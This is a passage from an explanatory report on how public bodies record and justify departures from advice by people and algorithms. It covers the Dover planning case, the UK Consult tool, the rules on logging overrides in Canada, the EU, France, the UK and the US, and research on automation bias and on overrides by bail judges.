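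The councillors' reasons, according to the minutes, were that the economic benefits justified the harm, that screening would reduce it, and that building fewer homes might put the project at risk. But the minutes did not record why the councillors rejected the consultants' advice on viability, or why they expected screening to work when their officers doubted it. CPRE Kent, a countryside charity that had objected to the plan, challenged the permission. The Court of Appeal quashed it, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

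### What a sufficient reason looks like

The Supreme Court's test was whether the reasons left genuine doubt about what the committee had decided and why. Reasons can be brief and need to deal only with the main disputed issues. If councillors accept the officer's recommendation, they may not need to add anything, because a reader can assume that they adopted the report's reasoning. If they reject it, they can usually explain only the points on which they disagree.

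The Dover councillors would probably have given sufficient reasons if they had written, for example, "We accept that 521 homes would do more harm than 365, but we do not accept that 365 are viable, because the consultants assumed sale prices that no recent scheme in Dover has reached. Without the larger scheme we would probably lose the hotel, and we give its jobs more weight than the extra harm." Even if the councillors were wrong about the prices, an objector would know which claim to check, and a court could see that they had understood the advice.

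The ministers' letter about Kids Company offered thin evidence, but it would probably meet the Dover standard too, because it made clear what they had decided and why. The standard ensures only that readers can understand a decision, so a bad decision can still meet it.

The standard adapts easily to the invented home-care case. The assessor could accept the program's result for daytime needs and explain the danger at night, without having to justify the whole package.

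### Objectors in the same record

A planning officer's report includes objections alongside the evidence and the recommendation. Councils usually publish objectors' letters in full, and many let objectors speak briefly at the meeting. If a resident writes that a junction is already dangerous, the officer might report the objection, add the highway engineer's opinion and advise how much weight to give it. Councillors who reject the advice therefore have the objection in front of them, and the resident can check whether anyone addressed it.

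An objector can also enforce the duty to give reasons, as CPRE Kent did. US kidney patients are in a much weaker position because they may never learn that staff skipped them. Ministerial directions are also weaker in this respect. Letwin and Hancock's letter described what Kids Company did for vulnerable young people but included nothing from the young people themselves.

The UK government collects outside views on national policy through public consultations, but it wants to hold fewer of them. A March 2026 announcement, *Ministers rip up consultation culture*, reported that a pilot had found 131 requirements to consult in 10 pieces of legislation. In *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (UK Government, September 2026), three senior ministers told their colleagues that there is no general duty to consult. They wanted formal consultations only where a statute requires them, where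 not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for consulting. They also plan to repeal many of the statutory requirements.

The ministers argued that consultation often misses the people whose views matter most, and they want departments to involve the public earlier and more directly. That could produce better advice. But a formal consultation leaves dated questions and written answers that a reader can compare with the final decision, while a workshop leaves a comparable record only if someone takes and keeps full notes.

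### Sorting responses with Consult

A large consultation can attract tens of thousands of answers in people's own words. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team that builds software for departments, developed a tool called Consult to sort them. It uses a large language model in two stages, with officials checking each:

1. The model reads the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, such as "cost to small clinics" or "risk to under-18s". Officials merge, reword, delete or add themes until they are satisfied with the list.
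2. The model assigns each answer to one or more themes on the approved list. Officials check the assignments and correct the ones they think are wrong.

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which drew more than 2,000 responses on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Because it was the first use, officials reviewed every response by hand. The UK government announced in May 2025 that the tool's results were nearly identical to the officials', and that the differences had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. Later that year it reported on a test with more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

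These results are encouraging for counting common themes, but they are weaker evidence that officials will catch the tool's mistakes. Twenty-two hours is about 1.6 seconds for each of 50,000 responses, so the experts can have read only a small share of them closely. Reviewers who see the model's choice first may also accept it because of automation bias, which would inflate the agreement. A fairer test would have officials sort a random sample before they see the model's answers.

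An accurate ranking of themes can also miss what matters most. If 4,000 people complain about cost and one engineer points out that a proposed safety limit is physically impossible, the engineer's answer may be the most important one in the consultation, but it would hardly affect the ranking and might end up under a broad theme such as "technical concerns". Officials therefore need to be able to read the original answers behind each theme and search for answers that fit no theme well.

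The corrections are worth keeping because they are departures from the model's recommendations. A log of the original theme, the corrected theme and who made the change would show which kinds of answer the model misreads. It would also let respondents check whether officials had removed an awkward theme from the list before the model counted it.

### What carries over to algorithms

Human advisers can discuss their advice before anyone rejects it. Heaton could have told the ministers what would change his mind, and a planning officer can answer councillors' questions at the meeting. Advisers are also responsible for what they recommend. The Public Accounts Committee can summon an accounting officer, and the Treasury's "acid test" is whether the accounting officer could defend the proposal if asked. A committee can also question the people who built or bought an algorithm, but those people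 may know nothing about one 82-year-old applicant's case.

This difference weakens the case for the usual rule that only departures need reasons. Councillors who follow their officer's recommendation can rely on the reasoning in the report. An assessor who accepts level 3 from a points table can at least refer to the 20 answers and their points, but a call screener who follows a score of 19 from a learned model has no reasoning to rely on. Requiring reasons for following a recommendation, as well as for departing from it, is therefore easier to justify for algorithms than for human advisers, and easiest for learned models.

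Ministers give only a few directions in most years, while US organ procurement staff have skipped kidney patients millions of times. No parliamentary committee could read a letter about each skip. Agencies would have to reserve full letters for the most serious departures and have auditors review a random sample of the rest. The UK's rules on algorithmic transparency call for a public description of each tool but not for reasons in individual cases.

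A ministerial direction protects the adviser, because the minister has taken responsibility in writing. When the advice comes from an algorithm, it is often the official who follows it who is protected, and some Allegheny staff did follow it against their own judgement. An agency could reduce this incentive to defer by holding officials equally answerable for the result whether they accept or reject a recommendation.

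Several features of the British procedures would also work when the advice comes from an algorithm. An official can keep a reason short by addressing only the point of disagreement. The file can hold the views of the people affected, in their own words, next to the recommendation. The agency can automatically send serious departures to a reader outside the chain of command, as accounting officers do with directions. It can also set a date for releasing anything it has to keep confidential.

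The Treasury's rule for changed circumstances would also be useful to councils. Under this rule, an accounting officer must consider whether an existing direction still covers a policy that ministers have extended or adapted. A council that repeatedly grants level 5 because of night-time needs could review those departures whenever it changes the questionnaire. If the new version covers night-time needs, they no longer justify a departure.

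## What five governance frameworks require to be recorded

The advice that British ministers and councillors reject usually comes from people. Several governments now have rules for advice from algorithms, but these mostly cover how an agency tests, describes and supervises a system, with much less on what an official must record when rejecting a recommendation. None of the frameworks in Canada, the European Union, France, the United Kingdom and the United States clearly requires a reason for every departure, and none requires a reason for agreement. Australia is still planning its framework.

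### A claim that the algorithm would have approved

In an invented example, a 50-year-old man with a damaged back claims a disability benefit. A model trained on past claims gives him a score of 74 out of 100, which is above the agency's threshold of 60, so it recommends approval. The official refuses the claim because the man relies on a specialist's letter from four years ago, and a newer letter reports that he can walk and lift normally again.

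Most of the rules are meant to protect people from a machine, but if anyone has wronged this man, it is the official. The man would want to know that the system recommended paying him, because an appeal citing that recommendation would be hard to ignore, even if the newer letter turned out to answer it.

Five questions matter to the man and to anyone who audits the agency: whether the agency must keep the model's output, whether it must log the departure, whether the official must give a reason for departing, whether the official would have needed a reason to agree with the model, and what the man sees.

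Ordinary administrative law often requires an agency to explain a refusal, but the explanation need not cover the departure from an algorithm's recommendation. "Medical evidence shows that you can walk and lift normally" is a proper reason for refusing the claim, even though it does not mention that a model had processed the claimant's file and recommended approval.

### System logs and human reasons

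A *system log* is a record that software makes automatically. For this claim, it might show that version 4.2 of the model returned a score of 74 at 9:14 and that user 311 entered "refuse" at 9:17. The software cannot record the official's reason, the sentence about the newer letter, unless somebody types it.

The log shows what happened and when, including that the official took three minutes, but not why the official refused. The typed reason can explain the refusal, but the official may write it a week later or leave out the real ground. The two records are most useful together. If the typed reason cites the newer letter and the log shows that nobody opened it, a supervisor can ask about the discrepancy.

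A log may also miss the departure if an agency runs the model in one program and records decisions in another, as many could. For example, the model's log would end with "approve" and the case file would contain only "refuse", so nobody would see the departure until somebody matched the two records by claim number. A legal duty to keep the model's log would not solve this problem.

### Canada: documenting overrides

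Canada's federal rules come closest to dealing with overrides directly. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers systems that recommend approving or denying a benefit, even when an officer makes the final decision. It also covers fixed scoring rules that people devised using their judgement, so a points table like the one in the home-care example could qualify. It does not cover programs that only apply clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute.

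The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied from 2023 required departments to document "the decisions of automated decision systems" but did not mention overrides. In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the government proposed extending this duty to a system's "assessments", which would include the man's score. Departments would also have to document "human overrides of the decision or assessment made by the system", complaints and unexpected impacts, and use them to find and correct problems.

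The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes, in *Progress on AI in government*, mentions better testing and monitoring but not overrides. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for Canadian organisations that use AI.

The proposal gives departments a good reason to collect explanations for overrides but does not explicitly require them. A department could satisfy the wording by recording only that an official replaced "approve" with "refuse". But it could hardly use 36 such entries to correct the system, because they would not show what the model got wrong.

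#### The impact assessment

Before a department puts a system into use, it must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The questions on procedural fairness, listed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), cover much of what a full record needs. The department must state whether its audit trail will:

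- capture all the system's recommendations or decisions
- identify the version of the system behind each decision
- show who the authorised decision-maker is
- help to generate an explanation.

Other questions cover training on automation bias and whether the department has a process to "log the instances when overrides were performed". No question covers why the official overrode or agreed with the output, or what the official thought before seeing it.

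The override question has little influence on the assessment's result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board sets the points by judging each question's relative significance. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points can deduct 15 percent from its risk score, so it can miss 15 mitigation points and still qualify. In one assessment made with an older questionnaire, the override log was worth one point.

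The deduction can change how much human involvement a system needs. Suppose a system has a risk score of 90, or 53 percent of the maximum, which is level III. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45 percent, which is level II. Under both the 2023 directive and the 2024 proposal, a human had to make the final decision at levels III and IV but not at level II. A department could therefore answer "no" to the override question, earn enough points elsewhere to get the deduction, and no longer be required to have a human make the final decision.

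#### What the Canadian claimant would see

The 2023 directive required departments to give clients an explanation when denying them a benefit, if the system was at level II or above. The 2024 proposal would add an account of "how the system output was used by human officers". For the man in the example, an honest account would have to include the model's recommendation to approve and the official's disagreement. This is the most useful wording for him in any of the five frameworks. It would not apply at level I. It also would not apply if an official granted a claim that the model had recommended refusing, because no benefit would have been denied.

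#### Published assessments

Because departments must publish their assessments, outsiders can see what they claim to record. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, a program with about 300,000 claim recalculations a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so the department can close cases in which it expects no change and send the rest to officers.

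The department reported that staff could override the system, that it logged overrides, and that its audit trail recorded every recommendation. It could therefore count overrides. But it also reported that the audit trail did not identify the authorised decision-maker, and that the system could not produce reasons. Users had no mechanism for giving feedback, so an official who knew why the model was wrong had no set way to report it.

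People whose cases the model closes are also in a weak position. Staff check a random sample of these cases, and an officer will recalculate a claim if the person inquires. The department said the model was 90 percent accurate in identifying unchanged claims, and acknowledged that the worst error would be to miss an increase somebody was owed.

Some of the assessment's own explanations are generic in Brandes's sense. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, and the questionnaire accepted them. Three of those answers were meant to explain why the impact on people's rights and dignity would be small, or brief and reversible.

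The Open Government Portal holds other assessments, including one from Veterans Affairs Canada on disability benefit decisions. Some assessments have been published late. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness told parliament that the only available assessment of the ArriveCAN border app dated from a year and a half after its launch.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A model that recommends whether to pay a disability benefit is a clear example. A tool that performs only a narrow preparatory task may not count as high-risk, unless it profiles people.

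The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers how to produce its output. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Poland's job-seeker questionnaire used fixed points, so it would probably fall outside the Act, although it affected access to help as much as many machine-learning models do.

Five articles bear on the invented claim:

| Article | Operative words | Effect on the record |
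|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | The software can produce logs |
| 14 | Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" | The official can depart |
| 26 | Agencies must keep logs for "at least six months" | The agency preserves the logs it controls |
| 27 | Public bodies must assess the "impact on fundamental rights" before first use | The agency describes its plans for human oversight and complaints |
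| 86 | People can obtain explanations of "the role of the AI system" | The claimant may learn how the agency used the score |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. In a benefits system, that should normally mean recording the system's score. But Article 12 does not list the official's final decision or reasons among the things to log, and Article 14 does not require the official to explain an override. Article 14 does require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

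The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a public camera. The log must identify the people who verified the result, and nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule requires sign-off to act on the system's match, whereas Allegheny County required it to reject the default. The double check does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

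The six-month minimum in Article 26 may also be too short for a dispute over a benefit. The agency must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and other laws may require longer. If neither rule required more than six months, the agency could refuse the claim in March and delete the record of the 74 in September. A tribunal hearing the appeal in November could then read the official's letter but not the recommendation.

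#### A decision "on the basis of" an output

The same article requires the agency to tell the man that it uses a high-risk system on people in his position. It is less certain that he can also get an explanation under Article 86, because that right covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of the system. The agency could argue that it refused him in spite of the output.

The agency's reading fits the words at least as well as the opposing one, and it would leave people harmed by an override with less protection than people harmed by the algorithm. A reasonable objection to the agency's reading is that the model may have influenced the decision even though the official rejected its conclusion. For example, its output may have led the official to notice a conflict in the medical evidence. The agency also cannot show that the output played no part unless it recorded what the official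 did with it.

#### Start dates

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those duties start.

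So there is no record of compliance to examine. Advisers already recommend more than the text demands. The law firm DLA Piper tells organisations to record and analyse overrides and to feed patterns of disagreement back into training and the model. A checklist from the EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, calls for oversight that is clearly defined and "properly documented". An agency could meet that standard by describing its procedure well, without explaining any individual override. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance.

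### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in force and covers both fixed rules and learned models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that contains suitable safeguards. An agency can avoid the article by having a person make the decision, so whether the article applies depends largely on what that person does.

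The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for the probability that a customer will repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA disclosed only the general method and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

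The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The bank could not explain the score to the applicant because it did not know the method. Without this ruling, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, because it would not have counted as having made the decision.

The judgment does not set a minimum rate at which officials must depart from scores for the decisions to count as their own. It also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, while a benefits agency often uses its own model. Within one agency, the question is whether the official has a real part in the decision. A similar problem arises there if the official approves every score, because the official is then only signing off the model's result.

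An overall departure rate can be misleading. Suppose a model recommends approving 900 of 1,000 claims and refusing 100. Officials refuse 50 of the claims recommended for approval but approve only one of those recommended for refusal. The overall departure rate is 5.1 percent, which suggests some independence, but officials depart from only 1 percent of the recommendations to refuse. The German court's finding also concerned what happened to people with low scores, so an agency should calculate the rate separately for each type of recommendation.

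A very low departure rate does not prove that officials approve recommendations unread, because they may agree with the score, as Polish counsellors apparently did with most profiles. An agency could also depart in 10 percent of cases by correcting obvious typing errors and approve the rest unread, so a higher rate is not proof of careful review.

Better evidence would include how long officials spent on each file, what they read, and whether they could and did consider facts that the model lacked. Similarly, the Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

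The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. An agency that records reasons only for overrides can prove human involvement where the official disagreed with the algorithm, but nobody would doubt it in those cases. Most claims that might count as solely automated are ones where the official agreed. The GDPR does not require agencies to record reasons for agreement as well as for overrides, but an agency that doesn't record both may struggle to defend itself.

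The man in the invented case gains little from Article 22, because the override shows that a person decided his claim. He can still request his personal data under the GDPR's general right of access. That data should include his score, if the agency still has it, and probably much of what the official wrote about him.

### France: how far the algorithm contributed

French law more usefully focuses on how much the algorithm contributed. Under article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, an agency that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must state this explicitly in the decision. The person can then ask for the rules behind the processing and the main features of how the agency applied them. These requirements cover fixed scoring rules as well as learned models, so they can apply to a points table that falls outside the AI Act.

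Article R311-3-1-2 lists what the agency must provide on request, in intelligible form and subject to secrets protected by law:

- the degree and manner in which the processing contributed to the decision
- the data used and where they came from
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations that the processing carried out.

For the invented claim, a truthful answer to the first item would be that the model recommended approval with a score of 74 and the official did not follow the recommendation. The code does not expressly require the agency to log departures, but the agency could not give this answer unless it had kept both the output and the official's decision, so the right to ask has some of the same effect as a duty to record.

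The French duty raises the same difficulty as Article 86 of the AI Act because it covers only decisions taken "on the basis of" the processing. The agency might therefore argue that the duty does not cover a refusal that goes against the recommendation. The reference to the *degree* of contribution weakens that argument, because it implies that the duty includes decisions in which the algorithm played a small part.

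Unlike a rule confined to overrides, the duty also applies when the official agrees with the recommendation. But an agency can answer without explaining the agreement. It could say that "the processing served as an aid to the decision", which would be true of every claim in the programme. A more informative answer would state whether the official checked the medical letters or just accepted the score, but the agency can know that only if somebody recorded it.

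A separate part of the code requires an agency to give written reasons, in law and in fact, when it refuses a benefit that people are entitled to if they meet the legal conditions. The man would therefore receive the explanation about the newer letter without asking for it. He would have to request the score, and he would learn from the statement on the decision that he can do so.

The Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, reports in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024; French text available from Vie publique) that it still receives few complaints about algorithms. People contest the result of a decision more often than the process, because they cannot see how the agency reached it or that it was automated. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that agencies comply. Someone who never receives the statement has no reason to ask for the details, so the omission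 is unlikely to be noticed.

French law is strictest about decisions made with no human involvement, which since July 2020 have been void if they lack the statement. No equivalent automatic penalty applies when an official signs each result, so French agencies also have an incentive to claim that a person decided.

### The United Kingdom: meaningful human involvement

The UK has a public register of algorithmic tools and a data protection law that covers individual decisions. The register follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government made mandatory for central government departments in 2024. A department must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes how the tool fits into the process, what "human decisions and review" take place, what training staff receive and how people can appeal.

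The man could learn from the register that the model exists and that officials may reject its recommendations. He would not find his score or the number of claims on which officials had done so, because the standard does not require either. Departments were also slow to publish records, and the Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 that January.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". In judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. If the decision is solely automated and significant, the organisation must give people information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

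The Act allows more automation than before, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as medical records, as disability decisions nearly always do. The agency therefore has a strong reason to show that its officials are meaningfully involved, and refusing a claim that the model recommended approving is about the best proof it could offer. As in the EU, the man would then lose the safeguards for automated decisions, though he could still request his data. Benefit regulations also let claimants ask for written reasons for a decision, and the common law sometimes requires reasons too.

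A minister can change what counts as meaningful human involvement by regulation, which makes the rules "likely to be more fluid", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, says human review has two functions. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a safeguard that people can demand afterwards. In both cases, the review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent", not just a token gesture.

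The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has come closest to recommending that officials record reasons for accepting algorithmic recommendations as well as for rejecting them. In its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the 2025 Act, the ICO advises organisations to analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject a system's output. To do this, an agency needs some record of why its officials accepted recommendations, if only for a sample of cases. The ICO also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

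This is guidance, and an organisation can comply with the law in other ways. The ICO has since drafted new guidance on automated decisions to reflect the 2025 Act. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the draft requires organisations to explain clearly how they make decisions and treats explainability as a legal requirement, even for complex models.

### The United States: oversight without a required reason

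Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. A model that largely determines who receives a federal disability benefit would qualify. The memorandum does not bind states or counties, so it does not cover Allegheny County's screening tool or the scores that cities use to allocate housing.

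An agency with high-impact AI must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide "human oversight, intervention, and accountability". People affected must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements, and must stop using any system that does not meet them unless a senior official grants a waiver.

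None of these practices expressly requires an agency to log or explain an override. Monitoring will usually involve keeping outputs, and an agency could hardly hold officials accountable without knowing who rejected a recommendation, but the memorandum leaves the form of the record to the agency. Its 2024 predecessor required agencies to notify people when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision against them. The current text has no equivalent duty, so the man might be refused and appeal without ever learning of the score.

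He would get some explanation under an older law, the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to give a "brief statement of the grounds for denial" when they refuse a written request. As in France, those grounds would concern his back, not the algorithm.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that data on the "frequency and rationale with which humans overrule AI system output" may be useful to collect and analyse. This goes further than the Canadian proposal, which would require departments only to document overrides, not the reasons for them. The framework also calls for monitoring plans that include mechanisms for "appeal and override". But it is voluntary, and it does not suggest collecting people's reasons for agreeing with the system's output.

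Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, which help outsiders see where high-impact AI is used. But an inventory lists systems, so it cannot show whether officials at a particular office explain their overrides or approve every recommendation in seconds.

### How the five compare

Outside Canada, a person's protection often depends on how much the algorithm influenced the decision. The laws define the required degree of influence with terms like "solely", "meaningful", "principal basis" or "on the basis of". To apply any of these tests, an agency has to know how its officials use recommendations, but the same laws seldom require it to record this. Canada's directive largely avoids the problem because it covers any system that assists an official's judgement, even if the official rejects the system's advice.

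The table shows what each framework requires for the refused disability claim as of late 2026. "Indirectly" means an agency would find it hard to meet another duty without the record.

| Framework | Keep the output? | Log the departure? | Give a reason for departing? | Give a reason for agreeing? | What the claimant sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: directive and impact assessment | Yes | The assessment asks about a log; the 2024 proposal would require documentation | Not expressly | No | An explanation of the denial at level II or above; under the 2024 proposal, also how officers used the output |
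| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 for benefits | Yes, as part of the system logs, for at least six months | Not expressly | No | No | Notice that the agency uses the system; perhaps an explanation of its role |
| EU: GDPR, in force | Not expressly | Indirectly | No | Indirectly, to prove human involvement | His personal data on request, including any score the agency still holds |
| France: code on relations with the public | Indirectly | Indirectly | Only for the refusal itself | No | Written reasons for refusal; on request, how far the algorithm contributed, if the duty covers rejected output |
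| UK: transparency standard, 2025 Act and ICO guidance | Not expressly | Indirectly; the guidance advises analysing rejections | Guidance only | Guidance only | A public description of the tool; his data and written reasons on request |
| US: M-25-21 and NIST framework | Indirectly, through monitoring | Not expressly; NIST suggests it | NIST suggests it | No | Grounds for denial and a route of appeal, but not necessarily the score |

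## Whether a duty to justify overrides improves decisions

Most of the five governance frameworks let agencies choose whether officials must explain an override. The evidence on whether agencies should require this is mostly indirect. Researchers have studied whether accountability makes people check a machine's output, how good overrides are, and how scrutiny changes them. The main experiments did not compare officials in a real allocation programme with and without a duty to justify overrides.

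There are three main arguments for the duty. An assessor who wants to move an applicant from level 3 to level 5 on a hunch has to find a fact that supports the change, and may drop the idea if there is none. A manager can read the reason and question it. And if many assessors give dangers at night as their reason, the council learns that its questionnaire misses them.

There are also three arguments against the duty. An unsure assessor can avoid writing a justification by accepting the algorithm's level 3. An assessor in a hurry can type "higher needs", from which the manager learns nothing. The duty also makes an assessor easier to blame for a bad override than for a bad agreement, even where agreeing did more harm, because the file holds the assessor's name and reasoning for an override but only the algorithm's level for an agreement.

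All six arguments can be true of the same programme. The duty will discourage some departures, so its effect on decisions depends on whether those departures would have been mistakes.

### Three versions of one programme

In a hypothetical programme, an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Officials may depart from any recommendation. A light duty to justify departures requires a sentence of explanation, while a heavy one requires a full page and a meeting with a manager.

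| | No duty | Light duty | Heavy duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures | 150 | 50 | 10 |
| Departures that were right | 70 | 40 | 8 |
| Departures that were wrong | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials followed | 30 | 60 | 92 |
| Total errors | 110 | 70 | 94 |
| Share of departures that were right | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| Errors among agreements | 30 of 850 (3.5%) | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 92 of 990 (9.3%) |

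Compared with following every recommendation, each correct departure removes one error and each wrong departure adds one. A stricter duty to justify departures therefore reduces errors only if it prevents more wrong departures than correct ones.

The light duty prevents 70 wrong departures and 30 right ones, so errors fall by 40. Replacing it with the heavy duty prevents another 8 wrong departures but also 32 right ones, so errors rise by 24.

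Officials accepted 60 wrong recommendations under the light duty and 92 under the heavy one. An auditor who read only the departures could not see this difference, because 80 percent of departures are right under both duties. The auditor might even prefer the heavy duty, which produces fewer wrong departures.

The totals count every error as equally harmful, which few programmes would. Leaving an ill person with too little care may be much worse than paying for a few unnecessary hours. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as a wrong departure, the total harm is 170 with no duty, 190 with the light duty and 278 with the heavy one, so the agency would do best to let officials depart freely. The light duty stops being the best choice once following a wrong recommendation is more than two and a third times as harmful as a wrong departure.

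### Accountability and checking

Research on accountability and automation bias began with simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a computer aid that told them when to press certain buttons. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. On average, the students followed 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

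The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency can therefore benefit from an algorithm even when its staff miss errors that a quick check of other evidence would reveal.

Skitka's group proposed accountability as a remedy for automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested it on two groups of people. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A thesis by Wilkins cites the 2000 study as evidence that accountability improves performance, along with older work in which accountability reduced some biases and led to more complex thinking.

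Results for professionals were less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. In a later experiment with a decision-support dashboard, people checked more when told that the system could make mistakes, but not when told that they were responsible.

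The students in the 2000 experiment had to answer for their accuracy whether or not they followed the aid. A duty to justify overrides makes officials answer only when they disagree with the recommendation. The experiment therefore gives more support to requiring reasons for every decision than to requiring them only for overrides.

A benefits agency can learn little from the size of these effects. A pilot can settle a doubt by reading a gauge, but no instrument shows a home-care assessor the correct level of care. Accountability can encourage the assessor to look for more evidence, but it doesn't make more evidence available.

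### How good judges' overrides are

If most overrides are mistakes, deterring them should help. Some of the best evidence comes from bail judges in a large US city, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. By law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. An algorithm predicts that risk and recommends release or detention.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, it estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 70 percent to release. This separates skill from leniency, since a judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct.

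The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released many people of a kind that stricter judges detained. The researchers used those cases to help estimate how such defendants behave when released, then extrapolated to the defendants whom nearly every judge detained.

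Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

On these figures, the average judge resembles an official in the "no duty" column, whose overrides do more harm than good. Yet a rule that reduced every judge's overrides equally would also restrict the best judges. Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, so a court could not have identified the good ones by comparing those rates. They also overrode it at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

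The judges' reasons might have been more revealing. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. In the researchers' survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

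If the file showed that one judge kept citing out-of-state addresses, the court would have something specific to correct. But few judges would give "race" as a reason on a form that a supervisor reads, and a judge unsettled by yesterday's case may not realise that it affected today's. The survey also asked about decisions in general, so it does not show that judges would give accurate reasons for particular ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in courts, that the study covered only 62 judges, so the successful 10 percent are about six people.

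Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a test made worse hires, and in which most departures by doctors from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

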